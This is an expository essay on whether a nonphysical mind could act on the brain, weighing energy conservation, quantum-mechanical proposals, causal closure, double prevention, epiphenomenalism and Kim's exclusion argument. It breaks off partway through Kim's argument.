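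W. D. Hart suggested that minds have energy. He imagined a disembodied person who sees by absorbing a little of the light passing through the place they are looking from, which turns into visual experience at a fixed rate. Cucu and Pitts ask which change in a belief or desire would balance the energy of a one-gram mass moving at two metres per second. Hart's view would need such an answer for every mental state, as well as equations for how mental energy changes. Thoughts would then follow those equations whether or not they followed reasons. It would also be hard to say why such a mind was not simply a new kind of physical thing.

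### General relativity

Some dualists have appealed to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists disagree about whether energy is conserved in that theory, because it is hard to say where the energy of a gravitational field is located. Ulrich Mohrhoff and Robin Collins have each argued that there is therefore no conservation law for a mind to break when it moves the brain.

Pitts (2019) argues in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* that general relativity makes it harder for a mind to act on the brain. Einstein's equations link matter to the curvature of space and time so tightly that it is hard to add an outside influence. In the simplest model, a single number at each point in space and time represents the mind's influence, and the equations require that number to be the same everywhere and always. No human mind acts equally on its own brain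 and everywhere else, so in this model its influence must be zero.

Unlike Leibniz's argument, this one does not assume that minds have no influence. But the equations can eliminate at most four such numbers at each point, so they might not rule out a more complicated influence. Pitts himself describes the theory's resistance to such influence as not very strong.

### What calorimeters could miss

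Physiologists have checked the energy balance of whole animals and people. In the early 1890s Max Rubner kept dogs in a calorimeter, a chamber that measures the heat given off inside it. He compared this heat with the energy release he calculated from the dogs' food, breath and waste. Over several weeks the two totals agreed to within one percent. Around 1900 Wilbur Atwater and Francis Benedict did the same with human volunteers, who lived in a sealed chamber for days and in some experiments pedalled a stationary bicycle. Averaged over many days, the totals agreed to within a few tenths of a percent, though in single experiments they could differ by more.

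These results counted heavily against vitalism, the view that living things run on a special force. They matter much less to interactionism. Descartes thought that stomachs and muscles were machines, so he would have expected the same results. A mind might also need very little energy to affect the brain, just as a finger on a trigger supplies almost none of the energy of the bullet. Neurons use energy to pump sodium ions out through their membranes, leaving more sodium outside than inside. When sodium channels open, the ions rush back in and start a nerve impulse, so a mind would only have to open the channels.

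The energy a mind would need to move the brain is small and can be estimated. The natural unit is thermal energy, the typical energy of random molecular motion, which is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. Opening a sodium channel moves roughly twelve electron charges across a membrane voltage of about a tenth of a volt, which takes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or about fifty times the thermal energy. A deliberately high estimate assumes that the mind must open a thousand channels to fire one neuron and that it fires all 86 billion neurons in the brain once a second.

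| Quantity | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| Thermal energy at body temperature | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Opening one sodium channel | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Firing every neuron once a second for a day | about 1.5 |
| An error of 0.2 percent in a day's energy use | about 20,000 |
| A person's energy use in a day | about 10,000,000 |

Even this implausibly active mind would add less than a ten-thousandth of the smallest amount of energy that a calorimeter accurate to 0.2 percent could detect. A mind that acted only when someone made a decision would add far less. Broad called the physiological experiments "completely irrelevant" to interactionism, and he was nearly right about that.

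An influence could be too small for a calorimeter to detect, but that is no evidence that it exists. A better test would be to see whether ion channels in a living brain ever open when the surrounding voltage and chemistry would not cause them to. Pitts says this is a question for neuroscientists, and it is much harder to study than the heat of a whole body.

### Room in quantum mechanics?

Some dualists hope that a mind could act without breaking any physical law, because quantum mechanics generally gives only the probabilities of events. The idea that chance leaves room for the will is ancient. The Faraday Institute (2020) traces it to Epicurus and Lucretius, who were not dualists.

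The best-known proposal comes from the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles (1992). When an impulse reaches the end of a nerve fibre, the fibre may or may not release a packet of the chemical that signals to the next cell. Beck and Eccles thought that a quantum event triggers the release and that the mind can make this event more likely. They calculated that at about body temperature, and over about the width of an atom, quantum effects outweigh thermal ones for anything up to six times as heavy as a hydrogen atom.

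David Wilson (1999) asked how large a disturbance could go undetected within the limits of quantum uncertainty. The more energy a disturbance involves, the shorter the time it could go undetected. According to Cucu's *Does Consciousness-Collapse Quantum Mechanics Facilitate Dualistic Mental Causation?* (2020), Wilson found that the breaking of a single hydrogen bond, one of the weaker bonds in biology, could go undetected for only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. Ion channels take around a thousandth of a second to have a useful effect, which is hundreds of billions of times longer.

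The neuroscientist Peter Clarke made a similar case in *Neuroscience, quantum indeterminism and the Cartesian soul* (2014). Over a hundredth of a second, the same trade-off allows about 5 × 10⁻³³ joules, nearly a trillion times less than the thermal energy. Brain cells have to work reliably despite thermal noise, so it is hard to see how they could respond to something so much weaker.

Jean Burns argues in *Quantum fluctuations and the action of the mind* that collisions could magnify such tiny changes. If the mind shifted molecules within the limits of uncertainty, later collisions could make them travel in the same direction, and about 80 molecules moving together could break a strong chemical bond. Each shift may be permissible on its own, but the probabilities don't predict that 80 molecules would line up whenever someone wants to move, just as they don't predict that a fair die would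 land on six 80 times in a row.

The same difficulty affects Beck and Eccles. Wilson's and Clarke's figures count mainly against a mind that supplies energy, and less against one that only changes the odds of something the brain was about to do anyway. But the Born rule already sets those odds. It gives the probability of each outcome of a quantum measurement, and experiments confirm it very well. If a brain is in a state with an even chance of raising an arm, then over many such occasions the arm must go up about half the time, whatever the person wants. The mind could choose the occasions only if its choices happened to come out even. Otherwise it would break a law of physics, though not the conservation of energy.

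### Consciousness and collapse

A more ambitious idea is that consciousness plays a role in quantum mechanics itself. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as spin up and spin down, yet a measurement always finds one or the other. On the standard view, the superposition "collapses" when someone measures it, but physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement. Building on work by John von Neumann, Eugene Wigner proposed in the 1960s that consciousness causes the collapse. If so, a mind might move the body by collapsing superpositions in the brain.

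Cucu, who is sympathetic to interactionism, doubts that having minds collapse quantum states would even protect energy conservation. A particle may be in a superposition of a higher and a lower energy. Before the collapse, quantum theory gives only an average of the two, and afterwards the particle has one or the other, so its energy seems to have changed. Conservation might hold on average over many particles, but only if minds collapse them in the right proportions. This objection is not decisive, because physicists take seriously some theories in which collapses happen without minds and energy conservation fails slightly. But it removes much of the reason for bringing in quantum mechanics.

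The physicist Henry Stapp, in *Quantum Interactive Dualism*, offers the theory as an alternative to deterministic classical physics. In his account, as Cucu describes it, the mind in effect asks the brain a yes-or-no question, such as "Am I moving my finger?", and the answer is yes with a probability of at most one half. If the answer is yes, the mind keeps asking. Rapidly repeated measurements tend to hold a quantum system in the same state, which is called the quantum Zeno effect, so the repeated questions keep the brain in the "yes" state long enough for the finger to move.

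One problem is that the answer may be no. The philosopher David Bourget estimated that the mind has time for two to five attempts in the tenth of a second available for a decision. Two attempts would both fail 25 percent of the time, and five would all fail about 3 percent of the time. People who decide to move a finger fail far less often. Stapp replied that the attempts might be less than a thousandth of a second apart, which would allow a hundred or more. There is no independent evidence for this, and asking so quickly might not help, since the effect that holds a yes in place should also hold a no.

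The Zeno effect is also a problem for Chalmers. He and Kelvin McQueen have explored the idea that consciousness depends on a physical property that can never be in a superposition. Such a property would in effect be constantly measured, so it could not change by itself, and a person's experience would be stuck. They suggest instead that the property can enter superpositions that soon collapse, and that larger ones collapse sooner. Cucu objects that our experience would then be briefly indefinite at times, which nobody seems to have noticed.

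Superpositions are also fragile in warm, wet tissue. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the relevant superpositions in a neuron would be disrupted by their surroundings within 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Newer simulations of bacterial ion channels suggest that quantum effects lasting about 10⁻¹² seconds help ions get through. But the ions in these simulations pass through without a mind acting on them.

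Cucu concludes that an interactionist must say either that minds obey the quantum probabilities, in which case people do not freely control what they do, or that minds alter them, in which case the laws of quantum mechanics fail where minds act. An interactionist who accepts the second option could just as well have said that the conservation of energy fails where minds act, without appealing to quantum mechanics.

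## Does every physical event have a complete physical cause?

Interactionists can consistently say that energy conservation fails wherever a mind acts on a brain. Many physicalists therefore rely on a principle that doesn't involve energy, causal closure, which holds that every caused physical event has a complete physical cause. If closure is true, tracing a hand movement back through the muscles and nerves would never lead to a point where a nonphysical cause was needed. Vicente (2006), in *On the Causal Completeness of Physics*, notes that closure is not a law found in physics textbooks, so physicalists have to justify it.

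### Versions of the principle

Montero, in *Varieties of Causal Closure*, separates several claims that go by the same name.

| Version | Claim | Dualists who can accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause | Parallelists, epiphenomenalists, some interactionists |
| Weak, allowing for chance | Physical causes either determine each caused physical event or fully fix its chances | Parallelists, epiphenomenalists, some interactionists |
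| Strong | Physical events have only physical causes | Parallelists, epiphenomenalists |
| Two-way | Nothing physical causes anything nonphysical, or the reverse | Parallelists |

Suppose a woman's mouth is dry, she feels thirsty, and she reaches for a glass. Parallelists think the dryness does not cause the thirst and the thirst does not cause the reach, so they can accept all four versions. Epiphenomenalists think the dryness causes a nonphysical feeling of thirst, so they must reject the two-way version. They can accept the strong version because they think the feeling does not move her arm.

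More surprisingly, an interactionist can accept the weak version. Lowe (2000) explains how in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*. Suppose an event in the woman's brain, 100 milliseconds before she reaches, produces a nonphysical feeling of thirst 10 milliseconds later, and this feeling helps to cause the reach. The brain event is sufficient for the reach because it is sufficient for everything in between, including the thirst. So the reach has a sufficient physical cause even though something nonphysical also helped to cause it.

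Physicalists close this loophole by adding that the physical cause must be immediate, with no nonphysical link between it and its effect. Lowe thinks this goes beyond the evidence. Finding a sufficient physical cause at 100 milliseconds does not show that there is another at 90 and at every moment in between. But Lowe's alternative could be tested. If it is right, the state of the woman's brain and body at 90 milliseconds would not be enough to produce the reach, so a physiologist who could measure all of it would find a gap. Lowe suggests that physiologists already see something like this when they trace a movement back into a maze of apparently unrelated neurons. But they have not finished tracing those neurons, so this is not yet evidence of a gap.

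Lowe also objects that physicalists cannot fairly assume the strong version, because anyone who thinks that minds move bodies would accept it only if they already thought that minds were physical. The useful principle is therefore the weak version, with an immediate cause required and chance allowed. A mind that changed the odds of quantum events would violate this principle.

### From vital forces to nerve cells

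The best-known case for closure is historical. Papineau sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) and in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* (2005). Leibniz's physics implied closure because bodies changed speed or direction only when other bodies hit them. Newton's did not, because it allowed forces that act without contact and set no limit on how many kinds there were. His followers added magnetic and chemical forces to gravity, and some also added vital forces found only in living things and mental forces found only in creatures with minds. For more than a century, nothing in physics counted against such forces.

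That began to change in the 1840s, when a circle of young German physiologists wanted to explain life by physics and chemistry alone. Cranefield (1957), in *The Organic Physics of 1847 and the Biophysics of Today*, quotes an 1842 letter in which Emil du Bois-Reymond wrote that he and Ernst Brücke had sworn to prove that only physical and chemical forces act in the organism. Du Bois-Reymond did not meet Helmholtz until 1845, which casts doubt on the legend that Helmholtz signed the oath in blood.

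Helmholtz presented his paper on the conservation of energy in 1847. He objected that vital forces would make a perpetual motion machine possible. If a life force could briefly switch off a stone's weight, someone could lift the stone without effort. Once its weight returned, the stone would release energy as it fell, and the cycle could repeat.

Papineau points out that this argument did not eliminate mental forces. A mental force could conserve energy by storing and releasing it, as a spring does, and the phrase "nervous energy" comes from that idea. But the force would have to follow strict laws, so it could not arise spontaneously whenever a person chose to act.

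The 1847 group announced their conclusion long before they had the evidence for it. By 1874 their follower Adolf Fick was comparing the programme to the flight of Icarus, and most physiologists had returned to more practical questions, such as which nerves serve the heart. Du Bois-Reymond had once written that mechanics would in principle extend even to personal freedom, but in 1872 he listed free will among the problems science would never solve.

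Much better evidence came in the twentieth century. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured how the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre depends on voltage. From these measurements they calculated that an impulse should travel along the fibre at 18.8 metres per second, and they measured a speed of 21.2. Their equations used only ordinary electrical quantities. Biochemists had similar success with the processes inside other cells, and Papineau thinks that by the middle of the century few scientists still believed in special mental or vital forces. He adds that forces once thought basic, such as chemical ones, have repeatedly turned out to be combinations of a few forces that act everywhere.

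### How strong is the induction?

This case for closure is inductive. Andrew Melnyk describes it in two steps. Scientists can first find, without assuming physicalism, that the best explanations of many physical events include only physical causes. They then infer that the same holds for all physical events, including unexamined ones.

Papineau concludes that closure "by any normal inductive standards, has been fully established". That seems too strong. Vicente notes that belief in closure has come and gone. The Epicureans and Leibniz held it, and physicists held it again much later, so the belief may depend more on conservation laws than on the growing number of cases. Still, far more cases are known today than in Leibniz's time.

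Montero asks whether a failure to find mental forces is evidence that there are none. Someone who walks through an alley only by day will never see the cat that sleeps there at night, but that doesn't show there is no cat. Physiologists who look only for bodily causes may be in the same position. One reply is that a mental force would have bodily effects, such as neurons that fire without enough input, and physiologists would notice those. But much of their evidence comes from squid fibres in a dish, slices of brain and anaesthetised animals, where an interactionist would not expect a mind to be acting. There is therefore very strong evidence that nerve cells don't ordinarily have special forces, but weaker evidence that nothing special happens during a decision. The cells involved in decisions do, however, work by the same chemistry as the others.

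### The argument from particle physics

*Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (Carroll, 2021) argues from particle physics rather than from tracing nerve impulses. Brains consist of electrons, protons and neutrons, and physicists have an extremely well-tested theory of how these behave. This "Core Theory" combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. It leaves out dark matter and the Big Bang, but it should work wherever gravity is weak, which excludes only places such as the surroundings of black holes, and particles don't exchange too much energy when they interact. Experiments have confirmed the theory for exchanges of up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while chemical reactions in the body involve less than 10². Physicists would have to be wrong about the theory's range by a factor of over a billion for brains to fall outside it.

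An undiscovered force is unlikely to help the interactionist. A force strong enough to move electrons in a neuron would also move them in a laboratory, and physicists would have detected it by now. The number of particles in a brain, about 10²⁷, makes no difference because the same equation applies to any number of them. In Carroll's view, the theory predicts what each brain will do, and anyone who thinks a brain does something else has to change the theory. David Lewis made a similar point in 1990. If something nonphysical sometimes moves particles, he wrote, physics is "not just silent, not just incomplete—wrong."

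Lewis seems to be right, but an interactionist can accept that physics is wrong about brains. Carroll allows that mental influences might act on particles without following the rules of quantum field theory. But he argues that a serious proposal would have to say exactly how the equations change and how this fits the experiments, and he doubts that anyone can do this convincingly. The argument still generalizes from particles in laboratories to particles in people's heads. This is a good generalization because an electron in a brain is exactly like an electron anywhere else, but no collider experiment has tested the particles in a brain while a person makes a decision.

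The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has a more general doubt. She thinks the laws of physics describe only tightly controlled situations, and that we have no reason to apply Newton's laws to a dollar bill dropped from a window, since nobody can use them to predict where it will land. But physicists can explain that the prediction fails because they don't know every movement of the air. Their predictions improve when they know more about the air, which suggests that the laws apply and physicists are missing information.

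### What counts as physical?

Closure also depends on what "physical" means, which exposes it to Hempel's dilemma. If "physical" means whatever current physics includes, closure is probably false, because physicists are likely to discover new basic causes, which would count as nonphysical. If it means whatever a finished physics will include, closure has very little content, because a finished physics might include experiences.

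Papineau suggests several definitions that avoid both problems. One would count as physical anything that is not essentially mental or biological. A narrower one would count only things like those in current physics, which exist throughout space and time and obey simple mathematical laws. Another would equate the physical with the microscopic.

Montero prefers to define the physical as what is not mental at the most basic level, since that is what dualists and physicalists disagree about. On this definition, a complete physics does not require closure, although philosophers such as Kim have argued that it does. If Wigner had been right that consciousness collapses quantum states, physicists could have studied consciousness as one more basic feature of the world, and their theory might have been complete even though closure was false. The general success of physics is therefore not evidence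 for closure in her sense. The evidence has to be that scientists have looked for basic mental influences where they should show up and have found none.

Physicalists have a simpler solution in the dispute about minds. They can use "physical" to mean the particles and forces of the Core Theory and claim closure only for ordinary conditions on Earth. Discoveries about dark matter would then not affect their claim. They would give up closure for the universe as a whole, but arguments about brains don't require it.

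### Preventing a preventer

Some philosophers accept everything physicists have found but deny that closure follows from it. They rely on double prevention, in which one event prevents another that would have prevented the effect. For example, a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy who was about to shoot down a bomber, and the bomber then destroys its target. Without the fighter pilot the target would have survived, so she seems to be a cause of its destruction, though she passed no energy to it.

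Tiehen (2022), in *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, applies this to billiards:

1. In the actual world, a cue ball hits the 8-ball, which rolls into a pocket.
2. In a second world, a nonphysical substance, ectoplasm, stops the 8-ball on its way. Energy disappears, so conservation fails there.
3. In a third world, ectoplasm is about to stop the ball, but another nonphysical substance, prevectoplasm, prevents it, as it always does. The ball rolls into the pocket and no energy disappears.

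The third world has the same physical events and laws as ours. But if the prevectoplasm had not acted, the ball would not have reached the pocket, so something nonphysical was among the causes. Closure is false in that world, so physical truths alone cannot entail closure.

Phil Dowe and others would reply that a cause must pass on energy or some other conserved quantity, so the prevectoplasm causes nothing. Tiehen thinks this reply would create a serious problem for physicalists, because human action may itself depend on double prevention. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, hold back movements with a constant signal and release a movement by pausing that signal. If double preventers are not causes, it is hard to see how even a physical decision could cause an arm to rise. Tiehen's example seems to succeed, but only against those who think that physics logically guarantees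 closure. Physicalists who rely on induction can agree with him and add that nobody has any evidence of ectoplasm.

Gibb, in *Physical Determinability*, bases a dualist theory of action on double prevention. In her example, one neuron in Kate's brain makes a second neuron fire, which is about to make her arm rise. Kate has a nonphysical desire to keep still, which could stop the second neuron from raising her arm. But she has a stronger desire to flick a hair from her eye, which blocks the desire to keep still, so her arm rises. The stronger desire acts only on another desire, so it doesn't push any matter or use any physical energy. Gibb calls it an enabler of the movement, not a cause, but thinks the neurons alone were not enough to produce the movement.

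An obvious objection is that the desire to keep still might one day go unopposed, interfere with the neurons and violate energy conservation. Gibb replies that this never happens, because the brain event that sets off the first neuron also produces the stronger desire. This makes the theory consistent, but it means that Kate's arm always moves as it would if her neurons worked alone. Even when she keeps still, the explanation must lie in her neurons, because her desire to keep still never stops anything. It is hard to see what could count as evidence for such a theory.

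### Does fundamental physics have causes at all?

In 1913 Bertrand Russell argued that advanced science does not need the notion of cause, a view separate from Russellian monism. Tiehen uses a modern form of this view against the inductive case for closure. Causes normally come before their effects, but the basic equations of physics work equally well in both directions of time. We also pick out one local event, such as the striking of a match, as the cause of another, which the equations don't do. To calculate what a brain will do over the next tenth of a second, a physicist would in principle need to know the state of everything within 30,000 kilometres, because light can travel that far in that time. In those terms, Oswald's shot was no more a cause of Kennedy's death than a philosophy article published in 1951.

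If fundamental physics contains no causes, it provides no examples of physical events with physical causes, and Melnyk's induction loses what might have been its best evidence. Physicalists could look for examples in thermodynamics or chemistry, or they could drop the word "cause" and say that a region's physical state, together with the laws, fixes what happens next or the chances of what happens next. Carroll's argument already takes roughly this form. Interactionists who think that minds make a difference to neurons would have to deny the new principle just as they denied the old one, so Russell's point changes the wording of the dispute more than its substance.

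### What starts a voluntary movement?

Cucu, in *Turning the Tables*, attacks closure where the evidence for it is thinnest. He asks what starts a voluntary movement, meaning one that a person makes without any outside cue. Activity typically rises first in the basal ganglia, then at the front of the cortex, then in the areas that prepare and command movement. A neuron usually speeds up because other neurons excite it. Cucu argues that this cannot go back forever, so some neuron or group of neurons must speed up first. He knows of no research into what makes it do so, and he considers the known mechanisms one at a time:

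- **An outside stimulus.** Movements made in response to a cue take a different path through the brain.
- **Hormones.** They generally act too slowly.
- **Pacemaker cells, which fire by themselves.** Cucu thinks that they are known only in the heart, and that they are too regular to explain irregular choices.
- **Proteins that change shape and open a channel or release a chemical signal.** The substances known to cause this directly are drugs and poisons from outside the body. Chance collisions with unusually fast molecules seem too rare, and quantum events do not fit the pattern of voluntary acts.

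Cucu concludes that the proteins probably change shape using energy that comes from no physical source, and that a nonphysical mind is the most natural candidate for the source. He concedes that future research may find an ordinary mechanism.

Cucu is wrong about pacemaker cells, which neuroscientists have found in many parts of the brain, including the cerebellum, the centres that control breathing, and the basal ganglia, where his own sequence begins. In slices of brain tissue, some of these cells keep firing after experimenters block all signals from other cells. They fire fairly regularly when isolated, but much less regularly when they receive input from other neurons. The basal ganglia release movements by pausing an inhibitory signal, so one group of cells can speed up because another has slowed down.

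Chance events may not be too rare either. Cucu cites an estimate from frog muscle that each release site spontaneously lets out a packet of chemical signal once every 100 to 1,000 seconds, but he also says that one neuron can connect with up to 10,000 others. If a neuron received packets from that many sites at the same rate, 10 to 100 would reach it every second. One packet seldom makes a neuron fire, but several at once can trigger one that is already close to firing.

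There may be no first neuron. Neurons in a living brain are never all silent, and they excite one another in loops, so a small chance coincidence in their firing can grow, much as a traffic jam can form without any particular driver causing it. Neurons grown in a dish also produce bursts of joint activity, presumably without any decision being made. In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that background activity drifts up and down, and that people asked to move whenever they like do so when it crosses a threshold. On this account, recordings averaged over many movements show a gradual rise beforehand because each movement came at the end of an upward drift. Cucu replies that the drift might be an effect of mental activity. That is possible, but a physical network can produce such drifts by itself, so they are not a reason to assume that a mind causes them.

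Cucu is still right that nobody has traced a voluntary movement back through every cell involved, and his hypothesis is testable in principle. Experimenters could train an animal to press a lever whenever it liked and find the cells whose firing speeds up earliest before each press. They could then record the voltage inside one of these cells and the signals reaching it, and use recordings from other times to work out how the cell normally responds. If a mind acts on the cell, the cell should fire more than its input, voltage and own rhythm predict before voluntary presses, but not before presses made in response to a cue.

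A simpler experiment would be to block the cell's incoming signals with a drug. If the rise before each press disappeared, it must have come from other cells, and experimenters would study those next. If the rise remained, they would have to explain it by the cell's own chemistry or by something new. Finding nothing unusual in a few cells would not refute Cucu, who thinks the mind acts gently on an already active system. Measuring the thousands of inputs to even one cell would also be very hard. But an excess that appeared only before voluntary movements, and that no measurement of the inputs could explain, would be direct evidence against closure.

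## If physics is causally closed, what does consciousness do?

Causal closure is a problem only for dualists who think that experiences affect what people do. Suppose a cook picks up a pan with a hot handle. After a second it hurts, and she pulls her hand away. The causal argument for physicalism runs:

1. The pain causes her hand to pull away.
2. The movement has a complete physical cause, in this case activity in her nerves and brain.
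3. The movement does not have two separate causes, each enough to bring it about.
4. So the pain is that physical cause, or part of it.

People who defend premise 3 accept that some events have two such causes, but deny that this happens every time someone acts on a feeling.

Some interactionists, such as Cucu, reject premise 2. A dualist who accepts it can say that the movement does have two causes, that the pain is a hidden link in the physical sequence, or that the pain does not move the hand.

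### Two causes for one movement

The usual example of overdetermination is a firing squad in which two bullets hit the victim's heart together and either would have killed him. Such deaths are rare, and it would be a strange coincidence if every action that follows a feeling also had two sufficient causes. Thomas Kroedel, in *The Exclusion Problem*, replies that the comparison is misleading because the two soldiers fire independently, whereas dualists think that laws of nature tie the pain to the brain activity. If they do, it is no coincidence that both are present whenever someone pulls a hand away.

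This seems to answer the worry about coincidence, but it doesn't explain what the pain contributes. Eugene Mills, who defends overdetermination, raises this objection himself. A cause must contribute something to its effect, and the pain has nothing to contribute if the physical cause already determines every physical feature of the movement. Mills replies that a sufficient cause need not account for every feature of its effect. For example, a rock may be enough to break a window, but it doesn't explain why the breaking is the third in that house this year.

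The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an opponent can limit the principle to features an event has in itself, which excludes being the third of its kind. The speed and direction of the cook's hand are such features, and her neurons determine them. Mills refutes the general principle, but he doesn't find a feature of the movement for the pain to explain. If the neurons are enough, the hand would have pulled away without the pain, and most people who believe in mental causation want to deny this. Someone studying the movement would also never need to mention a nonphysical cause.

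### A cause that leaves no trace

E. J. Lowe's suggestion about the thirsty woman left a gap of some milliseconds in the physical sequence, which a physiologist could in principle find. In 2008 he proposed a version without the gap. In this version, an event in the cook's brain produces the pain at the same moment, and the pain makes the next group of neurons fire. A scientist watching her brain would see the first event followed by the firing, with nothing missing, and would naturally conclude that the event had directly caused the firing.

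Like the earlier version, this one is compatible with the weak form of closure and conflicts only with the stricter form, but here no experiment could reveal the conflict.

One objection is that it would be a coincidence if the pain always had the effect that the laws governing other neurons would lead us to expect from the brain event alone. Lowe doubted that it makes sense to call a basic causal law a coincidence. Ralph Weir objects that Lowe's theory is needlessly complex. If we remove the influence of pain on neurons, we get epiphenomenalism, which predicts the same movements with fewer causal links. Lowe could answer that the extra link explains how the cook can notice her pain and talk about it. But the identity theory explains this too, and is simpler than both Lowe's theory and epiphenomenalism. The charge of complexity therefore supports physicalism more than epiphenomenalism.

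### Experience as a by-product

Epiphenomenalists reject premise 1. They think activity in the cook's nervous system causes both the pain and the movement. In 1874 Huxley compared mental events to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the engine's work. Most people find the view absurd, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) suggests that this apparent absurdity may have persuaded more people to reject it than any other argument.

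Epiphenomenalists reply that causes are never obvious. A barometer regularly falls before a storm but doesn't cause it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. When someone touches a very hot stove, the hand pulls away before the person feels any pain, so the movement doesn't require pain. Pain could still help in other cases, but the example makes it easier to believe that the cook's pain only accompanies the real cause.

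Benjamin Libet's experiments seem to point the same way. He asked people to move whenever they felt the urge, and to report what a clock showed when the urge came. A rise in brain activity began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge, so many people concluded that the urge came too late to start the movement. However, if the rise is only the average of random upward drifts, as Schurger and colleagues proposed, it need not mark a decision the brain had already made. Libet's results also don't suggest that experiences have no effects at all, because the urge might still have caused the person's report of it.

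A related objection is that if feelings cause nothing, our actions are not really ours. Epiphenomenalists can still distinguish a woman who raises her arm from one whose arm someone else lifts, because different things happen in their brains and the two events may well feel different. Baysan's *Rejecting Epiphobia* defends epiphenomenalism against this objection and against the charge that it rules out self-knowledge.

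### Why do burns hurt?

Another objection is that natural selection can favour a trait only if it affects how an organism fares, so consciousness could not have evolved if it did nothing. Jackson, who was still an epiphenomenalist in 1982, answered this that year by comparing consciousness to the weight of a polar bear's coat. Thick coats evolved because warmth helps the bears survive, and the weight is a disadvantage that comes with the warmth. In the same way, evolution might have favoured the brain state that goes with pain, and the pain came with it.

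The comparison is imperfect because the coat's weight follows from the same physical facts that make it warm, while nothing in physics explains why a brain state should come with a feeling. But dualism in general faces this problem, not just epiphenomenalism.

William James had a better argument against epiphenomenalism. Things that help us survive mostly feel good, and things that harm us mostly feel bad. If feelings have no effects, evolution cannot have produced this match. An animal that felt delight when it burned itself, but had the same neurons as a normal animal, would pull away just as fast and leave just as many offspring. Epiphenomenalists seem to have to accept the match as luck.

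William Robinson, a contemporary epiphenomenalist, replies by separating two systems in the brain. One produces sensations, and the other makes an animal repeat or avoid what it has just done. Evolution can match these two systems, because both affect behaviour. Robinson then defines "pleasure" as whatever feeling results from the events that encourage repetition, and the match between pleasure and usefulness follows. However, on this definition, if those events had produced what we call agony, the agony would have counted as pleasure. The definition therefore doesn't explain why those events don't produce agony, which is what James wanted to know.

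Interactionists do better, but perhaps not much better. Given a law that pain makes animals pull away, evolution would favour animals that feel pain when they burn themselves. But this doesn't explain why the law gives that effect to pain rather than to another feeling. David Lewis argued that the laws might have linked a burn to some other feeling, and that feeling to the same movement. The cook would have behaved in exactly the same way, so it makes no physical difference which feeling she has. Lewis took this as a reason to reject the idea that experience involves a special kind of nonphysical information. An interactionist can avoid this problem only by saying, as Mørch does, that the way pain feels explains its effects.

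### Other people's pain and one's own

If pain doesn't cause behaviour, it is harder to see how the cook's behaviour could be evidence that she is in pain. We usually infer that other people have feelings because that best explains their behaviour. For an epiphenomenalist, neurons explain that behaviour, and each of us might be the only person whose neurons also produce feelings.

Robinson replies that we can reason from causes instead. Other people's bodies are built like mine, so a burn that hurts me probably hurts them. He argues that similar causes are a better guide to similar effects than the reverse, because quite different causes can produce the same effect. This seems a reasonable defence, though it still generalises from one case. It also helps less with creatures whose bodies are very different from ours, such as octopuses, for which much of our evidence is behaviour.

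The most serious difficulty concerns one's own pain. Suppose the cook says "That hurt." Her words are movements of her lips and tongue, so they have a complete physical cause. If the epiphenomenalist is right, the pain is not part of that cause, and she would seemingly have said the same thing without it. The same applies to everything epiphenomenalists have said and written in defence of their view. Chalmers discussed this problem at length in 1996 and accepted that a physical explanation of why he claims to be conscious need not mention consciousness.

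Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, attacked this position in a 2008 essay, *Zombies! Zombies?* He argued that when people notice their own awareness and say so aloud, their awareness must be affecting their lips. If it weren't, their brains would produce the same words without any experience, so the words would be false in the zombie world and true in ours only by luck. Chalmers replied in a comment that this was an argument against epiphenomenalism, not against the possibility of zombies. He was right, since an interactionist can accept that zombies are possible. But the argument is strong against the combination of zombies and causal closure, and some physicalists go further and say that once we can explain why people talk about nonphysical experience, we no longer need to believe in it.

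Epiphenomenalists have two main replies. One, from Robinson, is that we can know about something even if it doesn't cause our knowledge. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm because the two have a common cause. Likewise, the cook's words "That hurt" are reliable if the laws of nature guarantee that her brain produces them only when she has been in pain. Even interactionists normally think that several neural steps separate the pain from the words, and the last step doesn't show whether the pain or its cause started the sequence.

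The weakness of the comparison is that we learned to trust barometers by observing storms. Michael Pauen asks how an epiphenomenalist could know that there are laws linking brains to experiences. Establishing such a law requires remembering which experiences went with which brain states. But memories depend on the brain, and on the epiphenomenalist's view the brain would contain the same traces if the experiences had been different or absent. Alexander Staudacher answers that this is like asking people to prove that they are not brains in vats. Nobody can prove this, but we don't conclude that nobody knows there are tables. That is a fair answer to general scepticism, but dualists usually think we know experience better than anything else, so it is still odd that this knowledge should need the same kind of defence.

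Chalmers replies that a person's belief about an experience partly consists of that experience. The cook's belief that she is in pain contains the pain, so a zombie's corresponding belief would be different and would lack the justification hers has. This explains how she could know that she is in pain, but it doesn't give the pain any role in causing what she says. *In Defence of Interactionism* (Koksvik, 2006) argues that epiphenomenalism still makes the justification of such judgements independent of the experiences they are about, and that this is a decisive reason for dualists to prefer interactionism. Epiphenomenalism is consistent, but a dualist who accepts it must give up the ordinary idea that people talk about their experiences because they have them.

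### Kim's argument against physicalists

If pain is one particular kind of brain state, as the identity theory holds, then it moves the hand and the problem disappears. But many physicalists, impressed by Putnam's point that very different nervous systems might support pain, deny that it is any single kind of brain state. They hold that being in pain is a property distinct from any neural property, though it supervenes on neural properties and is nothing over and above them. Philosophers call this non-reductive physicalism, and say that the neural state "realises" the pain. Jaegwon Kim argued that it faces much the same problem as dualism:

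1. The cook's being in pain supervenes on her neural state but is not identical with it.
2. Her neural state is enough to make her hand pull away.
3. If one property is enough for an effect, no other property that supervenes on it causes that effect.
4. So her being in pain does not cause her hand to pull away.

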